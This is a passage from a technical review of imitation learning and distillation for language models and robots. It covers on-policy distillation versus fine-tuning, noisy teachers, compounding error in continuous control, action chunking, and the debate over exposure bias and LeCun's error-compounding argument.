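They tested the idea by distilling each of two 7-billion-parameter teachers into the same 1.5-billion-parameter student. Skywork-OR1-Math-7B raised the student's accuracy on AIME problems from 25.0% to 32.8%, while DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B raised it only to 27.1%. The estimated bound was also much lower for Skywork. That fits the theory, but there were only two teachers, and the estimates came from the same training runs whose results they were meant to explain.

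### When the teacher is a trained copy of the student

Zhang and colleagues also tested the case in which plain copying should be enough. They trained a copy of a model by reinforcement learning and used that copy as the teacher for the original. The student could represent this teacher because the two had the same architecture.

The experiments used three tasks. In Countdown, a 3-billion-parameter model had to combine given numbers into a target, such as 8, 3, 2 and 1 into 24. Another small model worked on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic word problems. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on DeepScaleR, a collection of about 40,000 harder mathematics problems. On all three tasks, supervised fine-tuning on the teacher's answers brought the student up to the teacher's accuracy. On-policy distillation from the same teacher was no more accurate and no faster.

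The two students fine-tuned on outside sources ended well below the ones that had learned from a trained copy of themselves. The source for Countdown was a set of reference solutions, and for GSM8K it was DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a far larger model that solves over 95% of the problems. The Countdown student also did much worse on numbers larger than those it had trained on. The GSM8K student lost more than 2 points on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with at most half a point when the copy was the teacher.

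This is good evidence that fine-tuning can work very well with the right teacher. It doesn't show that interaction helps a student that has the wrong one, because Zhang and colleagues didn't run on-policy distillation with the outside sources. The tests also don't distinguish between a teacher that the student can represent and one that already resembles the student. The reinforcement-learning teacher began as the student, so the student was probably already likely to produce many of the teacher's answers before any copying began.

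### Teachers that make mistakes

Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, assume a capable student and an unreliable teacher. The title answers Foster and colleagues' paper, and Adam Block worked on both. At each step the expert acts according to

π_η(a | s) = (1 − η) π*(a | s) + η ν(a | s),

where π* is the clean expert, ν is a source of noise, and η is the probability that the noise takes over. The student sees only the noisy expert, but the aim is to do as well as the clean one. Copying the noisy expert would be easy, since Foster and colleagues' bound applies to it as to any other expert. But the student would then copy the mistakes too.

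In a recording, a noisy action also affects everything that comes after it. If a teacher slips in line 3 of a 100-line calculation, the other 97 lines may continue from a wrong number and show nothing about what the clean expert would have written. Suppose the clean expert is deterministic and the student knows exactly what the noise looks like. The formal bound for offline learning is then, up to a constant,

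D² ≤ (1 + η) × (1 − η)^−(H+2) × log(|Π|/δ) / n,

where H is the number of steps and δ the probability that the bound fails. The first two factors are the price of noise, and the second grows exponentially with H.

With interaction, the student's actions determine which states come next, and the noisy expert only labels them. If the expert mislabels line 3, one label out of 100 is wrong and the rest of the calculation is intact. Sriraman and colleagues use this idea in an algorithm called NAIL (Noise-robust Aggregation for Imitation Learning). It gives each candidate policy a weight and lets the weighted mixture act. It then asks the noisy expert for an action in every state the mixture reached, and raises the weights of the policies that best predicted those actions. A variant for deterministic experts doesn't need to know how much noise there is, if the noise is limited and doesn't concentrate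 on a single wrong action.

The table gives these bounds for 1% noise, leaving out constants. Numbers in the rows for a deterministic expert are multiplied by log|Π|/ε, and those in the rows for any expert by log|Π|/ε², where ε is the student's target D².

| With 1% noise per step | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Recordings with no noise at all | 37% | 0.004% |
| Deterministic expert, offline | 2.8 | 24,000 |
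| Deterministic expert, interactive | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| Any expert, offline | 175 | 2.3 million |
| Any expert, interactive | 10,200 | 1.0 million |

For a deterministic expert, 1% noise is a minor problem at 100 steps but a severe one at 1,000. The factor of 24,000 is close to the penalty for waiting for a recording with no noise, since only about one in 23,000 is clean. Sriraman and colleagues prove that exponential growth is unavoidable offline in the worst case, but their lower bound has a factor of η where the upper bound has 1 + η. The lower bound therefore guarantees a penalty of only about 230 at 1,000 steps and none at 100.

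The advantage of interaction is much less clear when the expert varies its choices. The data required by NAIL's guarantee grows with the square of the horizon, while the data required by the offline guarantee grows exponentially. NAIL's guarantee therefore requires less data on long enough tasks, but with little noise, those tasks may have to be very long. At 100 steps it requires almost 60 times as much data as the offline guarantee, and at 1,000 steps a little less than half as much. Both guarantees give upper limits, and the true requirement may be far lower. The proven minimum for interaction grows only in proportion to the horizon.

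### Tests with a noisy teacher

Sriraman and colleagues first trained very small transformers to add 31 numbers modulo 7, keeping only the remainder after division by 7. Each model output the running total after each number. When the expert was clean, models learned the task with most methods, and fastest with supervised fine-tuning.

They then corrupted the expert with 20% probability at each token, and made everything after its first wrong total random. Only about three recordings in a thousand were entirely correct. Supervised fine-tuning learned nothing from more than a million examples, and standard on-policy distillation also learned nothing, with either forward or reverse KL. The practical versions of NAIL reached perfect accuracy with both. They differ from standard on-policy distillation only in that the student always takes its most probable token when it writes, instead of sampling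 one.

Interaction wasn't enough by itself in this experiment because the teacher's advice became random after any wrong total, including one written by the student. A student that samples its tokens makes more mistakes, and each mistake makes the rest of the feedback worthless. Even with no added noise, the sampled version with forward KL stayed near chance. DAgger relies on an expert that can help after a mistake, and this teacher couldn't. The result shows the value of keeping the student on a path where the teacher is reliable, rather than of teaching it to recover.

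When Sriraman and colleagues varied the amount of noise and the length of the sums, supervised fine-tuning learned faster at some intermediate settings than it did with clean recordings. They compare this to the deliberate noise in DART.

The second test used GSM8K, with a 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model as the teacher and a 270-million-parameter one as the student. To make the teacher noisy, the researchers raised its sampling temperature from 1 to 4, which made it pick tokens more randomly. The teacher's accuracy fell from 60% to zero, and its answers often degenerated into random characters.

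With the normal teacher, all the interactive methods clearly beat supervised fine-tuning, and those with forward KL raised the student from 9% to roughly 40%. With the noisy teacher, supervised fine-tuning and standard on-policy distillation scored zero, while the versions with greedy writing still rose above the original 9%, even though the teacher never got an answer right. But a developer with a noisy teacher would simply turn the temperature down. The test doesn't cover a teacher's confident mistakes, which are harder to remove.

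### Whether distillation wins with a shared architecture

Sriraman and colleagues argue that a limited student can't be the whole explanation. They say on-policy distillation beats supervised fine-tuning even when the teacher is a reinforcement-learning model with the same architecture as the student. Zhang and colleagues tested that case and found no difference between the two methods. The disagreement matters because many developers now distil from teachers the same size as the student.

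The evidence so far favours Zhang and colleagues. Sriraman and colleagues support their claim by citing Agarwal and colleagues, whose students were much smaller than their teacher, and Thinking Machines, which extrapolated the fine-tuning result it compared against. Sriraman and colleagues' own GSM8K test used a teacher almost four times the student's size, so the student's limitations could explain the difference. In their addition task, the teacher and student were both small transformers of the same kind, and supervised fine-tuning did better when the teacher was clean.

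However, the GSM8K, Countdown and DeepScaleR tests don't rule out noise as an explanation. They measured whether the student could match the teacher, mistakes included, while the noise theory concerns how a student can do better than the teacher by matching what it would do without those mistakes. On-policy distillation didn't produce a student better than the teacher in these tests either, but the student sampled its tokens, and the theory calls for greedy decoding, where the student always picks the most likely token.

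An experiment could settle this by training a copy of a base model with reinforcement learning to serve as the teacher, then corrupting none, 1% or 5% of the teacher's tokens. Students starting from the same base model would learn by supervised fine-tuning, standard on-policy distillation, or distillation with greedy decoding. Each would get the same prompts and the same number of teacher-labelled tokens, with answers of about 100 tokens in one condition and several thousand in another. The experiment would compare each student's accuracy with that of the uncorrupted teacher.

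If the student's limits are the main cause, all three methods should perform equally well when the teacher is uncorrupted, at either length. If noise is the main cause, interaction's lead should grow with both noise and length. A lead without any added corruption would suggest that ordinary reinforcement-learning teachers are already noisy enough to give interaction an advantage. A second teacher with the same architecture but different starting weights would also help. If fine-tuning failed with that teacher and on-policy distillation succeeded, resemblance to the student would matter more than whether the student can represent the teacher.

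### Checking an answer instead of copying it

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, ask why training a reward model and then running reinforcement learning against it often works better than fitting the policy directly to the same data. Going through a reward model can only lose information. Their preferred explanation is a property of the task, namely that checking an answer may be easier to learn than producing one. A simple checker needs little data, and reinforcement learning then only has to search among the policies that the checker rates highly.

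Countdown is a task of this kind. Checking that 8 × 3 × (2 − 1) equals 24 takes three operations, but finding that expression may require trying many combinations.

Viano and colleagues describe a related result by Joshi and colleagues for tasks with several right answers. Suppose each of 100 questions has two right answers, and the expert habitually gives one of them for no particular reason. The expert could have any of 2^100 sets of habits, all equally good. A student that clones the expert has to use data to learn which set the expert has, even though the choice doesn't affect the reward. A checker that accepts both answers to each question would accept the answers from any of these sets.

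The student has to produce its own answers for the checker to judge, but it doesn't need an available expert, so this argument supports practice more than DAgger. The search for a good answer is also difficult, because a vocabulary of 1,000 tokens allows 10^300 possible answers of 100 tokens, and a checker that judges only complete answers provides no guidance on where to begin.

### Learning what each action is worth

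A *value function* gives that hint by estimating the total reward that will follow if the student takes a particular action and the expert then takes over. AggreVaTe relies on measured costs of this kind, but Viano and colleagues' algorithm, OVI (On-Policy Value-Based Imitation Learning), does not need them. It works through the episode one step at a time.

1. Run the policy learned for the earlier steps and record the states it reaches.
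2. Ask the expert for an action in each of those states.
3. From a set of candidate value functions, pick the one that makes the expert's actions look most superior to the student's.
4. Make the student more likely to take the actions that this function rates highly.
5. Repeat lines 3 and 4 many times, and use the average of the resulting policies for this step.

The procedure works because the expert's true value function is one of the candidates. Once no candidate rates the expert much higher than the student, the true one doesn't either, so the student must be earning nearly as much reward, though it may behave quite differently. The student therefore needs a model that can represent the expert's value function, but not necessarily the expert's policy.

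The number of questions the student asks the expert depends on the number of candidate value functions, not the number of policies. But it also grows with the fifth power of the episode length, so an episode twice as long could need 32 times as many questions. One variant reduces this growth to the third power, although the student still has to act much more often than it asks questions.

The same trick fails with recordings alone. Suppose two actions are equally valuable to the expert, who always chooses the left one. A student that knows only the values has no reason to prefer left, so it goes right about half the time. That takes it to a state that isn't in the recordings, where it may not know what to do. Viano and colleagues build a two-step problem like this in which a large class of offline methods loses at least a quarter of a point of reward, no matter how many recordings it has.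 A student that can interact goes right, asks the expert once, and learns what to do there.

OVI was tested on four simulated control tasks, including balancing a pole on a cart. The expert was a network with two hidden layers of 64 units each, and the students had between 2 and 64 units per layer. With 64 units, both cloning and DAgger did well. Both got worse as the student shrank, while OVI performed best at every size and still did well with only 2 units per layer. DAgger had the same kind of access to the expert as OVI but still declined, so interaction alone didn't make up for a student too small to copy the expert's actions.

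In a separate artificial problem, OVI closed the gap in reward much faster than DAgger, even though OVI's behaviour stayed as far from the expert's as at the start. OVI ignored the expert's arbitrary choices, which DAgger was gradually learning.

For a language model, OVI would replace the search through 10^300 complete answers with 100 choices, each among 1,000 tokens. The student would need a teacher that can continue its unfinished text and a good estimate of how promising each unfinished answer is, which some developers already train a *process reward model* to provide. Viano and colleagues haven't tested the algorithm on language models. They suggest trying it on distillation, because the student there probably can't represent its teacher's policy.

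## The case that text differs from physical control

The bounds of Ross, Bagnell, Foster and their colleagues treat a steering angle and a word alike, as actions a policy takes in some state. But a steering angle is continuous, so a policy can get it slightly wrong, whereas a language model picks its next token from a fixed list and either matches the expert's token or doesn't. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that with continuous actions, a cloned policy's error can grow exponentially with the horizon, even when the machine is stable and the expert's behaviour is simple. If this is why cloned robots fail, some of the lessons from robotics are about physics and don't carry over to text.

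### How a learner makes a stable machine unstable

A machine is stable if the effects of a disturbance die away. Simchowitz and colleagues assume the machine is stable both when left alone and when the expert controls it. The learner can still make it unstable, because each command the learner gives depends on the machine's position, which depends on the learner's earlier commands.

Suppose a robot arm is x_t millimetres from its path at step t, and the command u_t takes it to

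x_{t+1} = 0.9x_t + u_t.

Without any commands, the deviation shrinks by 10% per step. The expert corrects a deviation x with the command u = −1.86x, which makes the arm overshoot to the other side each time but end up 4% closer to the path. The learner's gain, the factor that turns a deviation into a command, is about 5% stronger than the expert's, so the learner uses u = −1.95x. Each step then multiplies the deviation by 0.9 − 1.95 = −1.05, so every overshoot is 5% larger than the last. The table shows the size of the deviation for an arm that starts 1 mm off.

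| Steps | No commands | Expert | Learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.35 mm | 0.66 mm | 1.6 mm |
| 50 | 0.005 mm | 0.13 mm | 11 mm |
| 100 | 0.00003 mm | 0.017 mm | 131 mm |

A test on the expert's recordings would hardly reveal the problem, because the learner's command differs from the expert's by 0.09x, and the expert soon makes x tiny.

This learner could correct its gain with more recordings of large deviations. Simchowitz and colleagues therefore construct a case in which the learner can't work out the right gain from the recordings. The machine could be either of two, and both move in two directions, say forwards and sideways. Some recordings show only forward movement, in which the two machines and their experts behave identically. The others never show how the expert corrects a sideways deviation.

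In both machines, forward movement pushes the arm sideways, and the expert's commands cancel that push. A learner that matches the recordings has to cancel it too, so any sideways deviation then develops independently of the forward movement. In one version of the construction, each step multiplies the deviation by 1.2 + k on the first machine and by −0.95 + k on the second, where k is the learner's sideways gain. The deviation shrinks on the first machine only if k is between −2.2 and −0.2, and on the second only if k is between −0.05 and 1.95, so no value works for both. With the best compromise, −0.125, the deviation grows in size by 7.5% per step on either machine, from 1 mm to about 1.4 metres after 100 steps.

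Only a small slip is then needed to start the growth. The construction supplies one by starting some episodes in a region where the expert's behaviour is too complicated to learn perfectly. If ε is the error that a good learner can reach on the expert's recordings, measured as a distance, then for at least one of the possible problems

error when acting ≥ constant × min{1.05^H × ε, cap},

where H is the number of steps and the cap depends on how smooth the learner's policy is. The factor 1.05^H is 131 at 100 steps and about 17,000 at 200. The result covers every method that learns only from recordings, even one that knows the costs. It assumes that the policy responds smoothly to the current state, has no memory, and adds the same randomness everywhere.

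If the machine is unstable by itself, the factor becomes 2^H even without those assumptions about the policy. Every method fails on some problem of this kind. In slides on *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning (when the action space is continuous)*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie note that such machines are common in aeronautics but less so among robot arms.

Simchowitz and colleagues also simulated the stable construction. During training, the cloned policy's loss on held-out recordings fell while its performance when acting got worse. Random commands did better than every trained policy because the machine was stable enough to damp their effects. Since they designed this machine to be difficult, the simulation confirms that the failure can happen but doesn't measure how often it happens to real robots.

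### Why a finite list of tokens escapes the argument

Exponential growth is consistent with Ross and Bagnell's T²ε bound, because their ε counts any difference from the expert's action as an error, however small. If the expert steers 3.1000 degrees and the policy outputs 3.1001, that counts as an error. Simchowitz and colleagues give a case in which a learner with n examples gets within about 1/n of the right action on average, yet matches it exactly with probability zero. So ε is 1, and the bound gives no guarantee. Foster and colleagues' bound gives none either, because it holds only if the learner reproduces whole episodes exactly with high probability.

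A language model can match an expert's choice exactly. If it picks the token the expert would have picked, there is no small deviation for later steps to multiply. It can still pick a wrong token, and the rest of the answer may then go badly, but more training data can make such mistakes rarer, and each one damages at most one answer. Rohatgi and colleagues showed that when the student can't match its teacher, error can still grow in proportion to the length of the text, which is much slower than exponential growth.

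Giving a robot a fixed list of commands doesn't help in the same way. ALVINN chose from 45 steering directions, but the road and the driver's hands moved continuously. Rounding an action creates a small error, and Simchowitz and colleagues point out that this error can also compound exponentially. Text avoids this problem because both its states and its actions are discrete.

Language models also have a memory, whereas the theorem for stable machines covers only policies without one. Simchowitz and colleagues use a simpler machine with two versions to show why memory helps. Both versions enlarge a deviation at each step, but one keeps its sign and the other reverses it. No smooth policy without memory can control both. A policy that remembers the last position and command can identify the version and bring the deviation to zero on the next step.

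Finally, the learner must not have an accurate model of how the machine responds to its commands. With one, it could reject every policy that would make the machine unstable.

### Committing to several actions at once

Many robots now use *action chunking*, in which the policy takes one observation, predicts a sequence of actions, and carries out several of them before taking another observation. Two systems from 2023, ACT and Diffusion Policy, made the method popular. According to *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026), nearly every large robot policy since then has used it. This is surprising, because a robot that goes up to a second without using new camera images can't react to anything that happens in that time.

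*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation based on stability, which applies to the arm above. Suppose the learner wrongly believes that a deviation stays the same without a command. It would then expect its gain of −1.95 to turn a 1 mm deviation into −0.95 mm.

1. The arm is 1 mm off, and the learner commands −1.95.
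2. It expects to be at −0.95 mm, so it also commits to a second command of +1.85.
3. The arm is really at −1.05 mm. A learner that looked again would command +2.05 and end up 1.10 mm off.
4. The learner that doesn't look gives the planned +1.85 and ends up 0.91 mm off.

After 100 steps in pairs like this, the deviation is 0.008 mm, compared with 131 mm for the learner that observes the arm at every step, because feedback multiplied that learner's error. The plan comes from an imagined arm that settles down, and since the real arm is stable, the difference between the two shrinks.

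Zhang and colleagues prove that with long enough chunks, the error when acting is at most a constant times the error on the expert's data, however long the task runs. The required chunk length grows only with the logarithm of the quantities that describe the robot's stability. The robot must carry out the whole chunk without using new observations, because predicting a sequence and using only its first action doesn't prevent the error from growing exponentially. On a simulated task of hanging up a tool, with 100 demonstrations, carrying out slightly longer chunks raised the success rate sharply.

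The machine also has to be stable on its own. Robot arms often are, because a fast low-level controller holds the arm at whatever position the policy outputs. For unstable machines, Zhang and colleagues recommend adding noise to the demonstrations, as DART does, but keeping its size fixed and leaving some demonstrations undisturbed. They prove that this removes the exponential growth without repeated rounds of expert correction. In their tests on a simulated humanoid, fixed noise was more reliable than DART or DAgger. Laskey and colleagues had found fixed noise a poor choice in simulation, so the best way to add noise is still uncertain.

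### What long chunks are really for

Two studies from August 2026 cast doubt on how much of chunking's success comes from controlling compounding error. In *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) argue that long chunks mainly make up for the robot's short memory. Most robot policies see only the last one or two camera frames, while the people they copy remember what they were doing. If a person pauses before gripping a table leg, two frames don't show how long the pause has lasted, so the policy may copy it forever. A policy that carries out half a second of movement before checking the camera again is more likely to get past the pause.

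They trained policies on four simulated tasks, including screwing a leg onto a table, and varied how many of 15 predicted actions the robot carried out before taking a new observation. With human demonstrations, success was highest at a medium number. With demonstrations from a program that needed no more than the two frames the policy received, success was highest when the robot took a new observation after every action or nearly every action. When they gave the program some human-like habits on the table task, such as waiting for a hidden number of steps, a medium number was best again.

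Zeng and colleagues also used the table task to directly test whether long chunks helped mainly by limiting compounding error. If so, other remedies for compounding error should make short chunks work better.

- With 100 demonstrations from the memoryless program, carrying out four actions at a time was best. From 200 demonstrations upwards, this advantage disappeared.
- Three rounds of a DAgger variant, each with 40 corrections that began partway through failed attempts, barely changed the best chunk length. They fixed missed insertions but not the endless repetition of a movement, perhaps because the corrections came from an expert with the same hidden habits.

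Longer memory had a much larger effect. With 200 human demonstrations and two frames of memory, six actions at a time worked best, but with 16 to 20 frames the best number fell to one or two. The results below come from a real robot that had to tip a single pill out of a bottle.

| Memory | 2 actions at a time | 4 actions | 8 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 frames | 50% | 60% | 75% |
| 8 frames | 90% | 80% | 60% |
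| 12 frames | 75% | 70% | 60% |

Each figure comes from only 20 attempts, so the differences between neighbouring figures could be due to chance. The overall pattern is more convincing because it also appeared in the simulations and on a second real task.

Lazzati and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in a different way. On Libero, a set of simulated household tasks with human demonstrations, they ran policies that chose a new action at every step but used an observation from several steps earlier. These delayed policies did as well as chunked ones. The person's action was also easiest to predict from the observation ten steps earlier, as expected if people take time to react. Lazzati and colleagues still find that chunking reduces compounding error, and they add that a chunked policy is more robust because it behaves like a group of policies with different delays.

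This evidence is still consistent with Zhang and colleagues' theory, since long chunks helped when data were scarce, even with a memoryless expert. But the effect it describes probably isn't the main reason chunking works on robots with plenty of data. This conclusion could change, because Zeng and colleagues tested compounding error directly on only one task.

Neither reason for chunking applies strongly to a language model writing an answer. The model's input already includes everything it has written, and adding a token produces exactly the old text plus that token. Zhang and colleagues note that when the learner's model of the world is correct, planning a chunk gives the same actions as deciding step by step.

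### Noise from the training process

Unstable behaviour can have causes other than data and architecture. *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise* (Block, Foster and colleagues, 2023) tested cloning under conditions made as easy as possible. The task was to make a simulated figure walk, and the learner's class of networks included the expert's. The expert always acted the same way in the same state and provided 1,000 demonstrations of 1,000 steps each. Held-out loss fell smoothly during training, but the reward swung wildly, even from one network update to the next.

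The swings continued when they supplied fresh demonstrations at every update, so a lack of data wasn't the cause. They traced the problem to stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard training method, which adds some noise to the network's weights because it estimates each update from a small random sample of the data. The noise barely affects a single action, but each action affects the walking figure's next state, and when the figure is close to overbalancing, a tiny change determines whether it falls.

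Larger samples and smaller updates reduced the swings but made training slower. Keeping a running average of the weights worked much better and cost almost nothing:

new average = (1 − γ) × old average + γ × current weights,

where γ is a small number. In a small informal test, collecting the data with DART-style noise also seemed to help.

This complicates Foster and colleagues' later argument for plain copying, because ordinary training may stop slightly short of the best fit, and in continuous control a policy that is slightly short of the best fit can perform poorly.

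Block and colleagues saw something similar in a language model with 270 million parameters, trained on simple children's stories. They had the model continue a story about a boy and a dog who find a ball, using the most probable token at each step. After one training update, the boy and dog fought over the ball in the model's continuation. After the next update they shared it, and two updates later the ball fell into a pit and a frog brought it back. Averaging the weights reduced the loss and made training more stable here too.

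The stories diverged, but none of these endings is a failure. Block and colleagues measured how much the texts differed, not how good they were. A walking figure usually falls over when it departs from the expert's path, whereas a story that departs from it may be different without being worse. The experiment is therefore good evidence that generated text is sensitive to small changes in the weights, but only weak evidence that this sensitivity does harm.

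### What changes when the state is a text

Adding a token to a text always produces the old text plus that token. Simchowitz and colleagues' proof that a nearly perfect policy can fail exponentially depends on uncertainty about what an action will do, so it does not apply to text. Neither does the stability argument for action chunking.

A developer can also restore any earlier state exactly. For example, they can test whether the third line of a calculation was a good idea by copying the first three lines and having the model finish from there 50 times. SEARN and AggreVaTe need this kind of trial, and on a robot someone would have to put every object back in place each time. The robotics lesson that an action's value is hard to measure therefore applies much less to text. The lesson that learners shouldn't make their mistakes in training also applies much less, because a poor answer can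 be discarded.

Labels are also easy to get when a teacher model supplies them, so the practical objection to DAgger is much weaker. This difference favours correcting the student's own text over training it to copy the teacher's, although Song and Zheng report that a student's faulty text can mislead the teacher.

Pretraining should also reduce the damage from covariate shift between a language model's fine-tuning data and its own text. Ross and Bagnell's worst case assumes that the learner may behave arbitrarily badly in any state the expert never visited. ALVINN started with random weights and learned about roads only from its training data. A language model has already been trained on forum threads in which someone posts broken code and someone else repairs it, as well as drafts, corrections and bad arguments with replies. A faulty answer is therefore less unfamiliar to it than the edge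 of the road was to ALVINN. But pretraining data also includes many bad arguments that nobody corrected, and a model that learns to continue those becomes familiar with the state without learning the right action.

Lastly, a model can write that it made a mistake. A correction such as "No, 7 × 8 is 56" takes a few tokens, and the answer can still end correctly. This would make the mistake recoverable in Ross and colleagues' sense. A van can steer back too, but only while it's still on the road. Whether models notice their errors often enough is an empirical question, and some formats leave no room for corrections, such as when the output must contain only a translation.

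### Agents that act outside the text

These advantages depend on the state being only text. An agent that runs commands, edits files or writes to customers adds its own tokens predictably, but it can't be sure what will come back, because that depends on software, settings and other people's actions that it may never have seen.

A version of the two-machine problem can arise here. Suppose one company's file system moves deleted files to a recycle bin and another's destroys them immediately. If the expert never deletes anything in the recorded sessions, an agent that learns from them can't tell the two systems apart. The resulting mistake would do all its damage at once, which is closer to Ross and Bagnell's worst case than to the robot arm's error, which starts small and grows by 5% per step.

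Errors could again grow exponentially if an agent repeatedly sets a quantity and then reacts to the result. For example, an agent might order stock each morning in response to the previous day's shortage or surplus. If it overreacts a little, the swings can grow just as they do for the arm. Writing the order as tokens wouldn't prevent this, because the stock level depends on the number ordered. But an agent can read the past week's orders and notice the pattern, which the memoryless policies in the theorem can't do.

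The other advantages shrink by different amounts. A teacher model can still easily suggest the next command, but it may be no better than the student at predicting what the command will do. Pretraining data includes many error messages but few records of any one company's internal systems. And an agent that emails the wrong person can write that it made a mistake, but this does not undo the email.

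How hard it is to restore an earlier state depends on the agent's environment. Lauffer and colleagues could rerun their coding agents on the same problems because a software project is easy to copy. Nobody can reset a live payment system or an annoyed customer to an earlier state. Robots vary in the same way, since a simulator can restart one from any state. A coding agent in a sandbox may therefore be more like a simulated robot than like an agent that handles real payments.

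The table applies these differences to the main robotics lessons. Its judgements about agents are mostly inferences from how their tasks work, because the experiments on chunking, memory and training noise used robots or short stories.

| Lesson from robotics | Holds for | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Tiny action errors can grow exponentially in a stable system | Neither, with exceptions | Tokens can match the expert exactly. Agents that repeatedly adjust a quantity are an exception |
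| Carrying out several actions before looking again improves results | Neither | An answer has no outside state to look at, and agents have a long memory and need to read each result |
| A low loss on the expert's data doesn't guarantee good behaviour | Both | The loss doesn't measure what happens after the learner's own mistakes |
| Training noise can change behaviour between neighbouring checkpoints | Both | Generated stories changed too, though nobody showed that they got worse |
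| Flawless demonstrations don't teach recovery | Both, but more for agents | Pretraining contains many corrected texts but few records of a particular outside system |
| Trying several actions from the same state shows which is best | Single answers | Any text can be restored. Agents need an environment that someone can copy |
| One mistake can ruin everything that follows | Agents | A later sentence can correct an earlier one but can't undo an outside action |
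| Letting the learner make mistakes in training is costly or dangerous | Agents | The cost is small in a sandbox and can be large outside it |
| Expert labels for the learner's own states are scarce | Neither | Teacher models supply them cheaply, though not always correctly |

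## Whether a language model's errors lead to more errors

Researchers can measure whether a language model usually recovers from its mistakes or goes on to make more. Their results depend a lot on whether the model reasons before it answers and whether anything in the context reveals the mistake.

### LeCun's (1 − ε)^n argument

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has argued since 2023 that autoregressive language models, which write one token after another, are "doomed". Suppose each token has a probability ε of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers. If these errors are independent, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability

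P(correct) = (1 − ε)^n.

PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* quotes a formula from LeCun's slides in which an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − ε)^n, where ε is the chance of an error at each token. By this formula, if ε is 0.01, a 100-token answer would be correct 37% of the time and a 1,000-token answer about once in 23,000 attempts.

| Error rate per token | Correct at 100 tokens | Correct at 1,000 tokens | Length at which half the answers are correct |
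|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 tokens |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 693 tokens |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 6,931 tokens |

This is a different kind of compounding from Ross and Bagnell's. The argument assumes a constant error rate, so the expected number of errors grows only in proportion to length. It also assumes that the model can't recover from an error, so a single one ruins the answer and the chance of success falls exponentially with length.

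LeCun has acknowledged that independence is a strong assumption. Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, recounts a 2024 interview in which Lex Fridman asked whether training data might make the process correct itself. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but questions whether errors are independent and unrecoverable, especially when a checking program guides the model. Recovery can make a large difference. If a model makes an error on 1% of tokens but repairs 99 of every 100 errors, only 0.01% of tokens stay wrong, and a 1,000-token answer is correct 90% of the time.

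The second assumption would hold if we counted as errors only tokens after which no correct answer is possible. But a model that can still write "No, that's wrong" should rarely produce such a token, so 1% would be a very high rate.

The error rate also needn't stay the same as models improve. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula around. If a model gets each step right with probability p, it completes a task with probability s up to a length of

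H = ln(s) / ln(p).

Raising the per-step accuracy p from 99% to 99.9% looks like a small gain on a test of single steps, but it lets a model complete tasks about ten times as long at the same success rate.

The forum post *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"* presents a further step in the argument, that a fix would require a huge dataset of models' mistakes followed by corrections, and that such a dataset is unlikely ever to exist. The post objects that the problem doesn't come from models being autoregressive. DAgger collects roughly this kind of dataset of mistakes and corrections, and a teacher model can now produce the corrections automatically.

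### The dispute over exposure bias

Language researchers had been arguing about this for years under the name *exposure bias*, the mismatch between the human text a model trains on and the text of its own that it has to continue when used. He, Zhang and colleagues (2019) reasoned in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation* that if the mismatch does serious harm, a model should write much better after human text than after its own.

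Researchers trained a transformer on Wikipedia articles and gave it the first 20 tokens of an article. The next 20 to 60 tokens were either from the article or written by the model, and the model then wrote 20 more. Continuing from real text improved the scores by at most about 1%, and the gain didn't grow with the length of the text. On a scale from 0 to 5, people rated the quality of the results 3.61 after 60 tokens of real text and 3.59 after 60 tokens of the model's.

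He and colleagues also shuffled the words of the real text. This did more harm, between 6% and 10%, but the model's writing improved again as it moved further from the shuffled part, which they called *self-recovery*. They acknowledge that a model that ignored everything before the current word would pass this test easily. The test therefore shows only that the writing didn't deteriorate, not that the model detected and corrected a mistake.

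Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022) applied Ross and Bagnell's bound to text in *Why Exposure Bias Matters* and came to the opposite conclusion. The learner was the smallest GPT-2 model, with 117 million parameters, and the expert was a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on Wikipedia. The learner continued 20,000 prompts of 50 tokens each, up to a total of 512 tokens per text. At every token, the researchers compared the probabilities that the two models gave to the expert's choices.

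Let ε be the average gap per token on human text. Over T tokens of the learner's own text, the total gap should be Tε if errors don't accumulate, and could be T²ε in the worst case. Arora and colleagues found that the total gap grew faster than the text's length, and they describe the growth as nearly quadratic. The growth rate depended on how the learner picked its tokens.

| How the model picks each token | Error beyond Tε | Repeated four-token sequences |
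|---|---|---|
| Always the most probable | 61% | 90% |
| Sampling from its own probabilities | 39% | 19% |
| Sampling more randomly | 25% | 16% |
| Human text | – | 3% |

The method of picking tokens doesn't affect ε, so the differences must come from the texts the learner had to continue. But errors accumulated much less than in the worst case. At 512 tokens, T²ε is 512 times Tε, whereas the largest excess in the study was 70%, with beam search.

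*Perplexity*, the usual test score for language models, does not measure this accumulation because it averages the log loss over human text rather than the model's own. In Arora and colleagues' data, the logarithm of perplexity correlated with ε at 0.9997, but with the error per token on the model's own text at only 0.40.

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Tianxing He and colleagues sampled tokens and used shorter texts, which should both reduce the accumulation of errors. Arora and colleagues' measure also heavily weights tokens to which the learner assigns almost no probability. Both studies used small models that often wrote nonsense, and neither tested whether a wrong answer makes the next answer more likely to be wrong.

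### Wrong sums in the history

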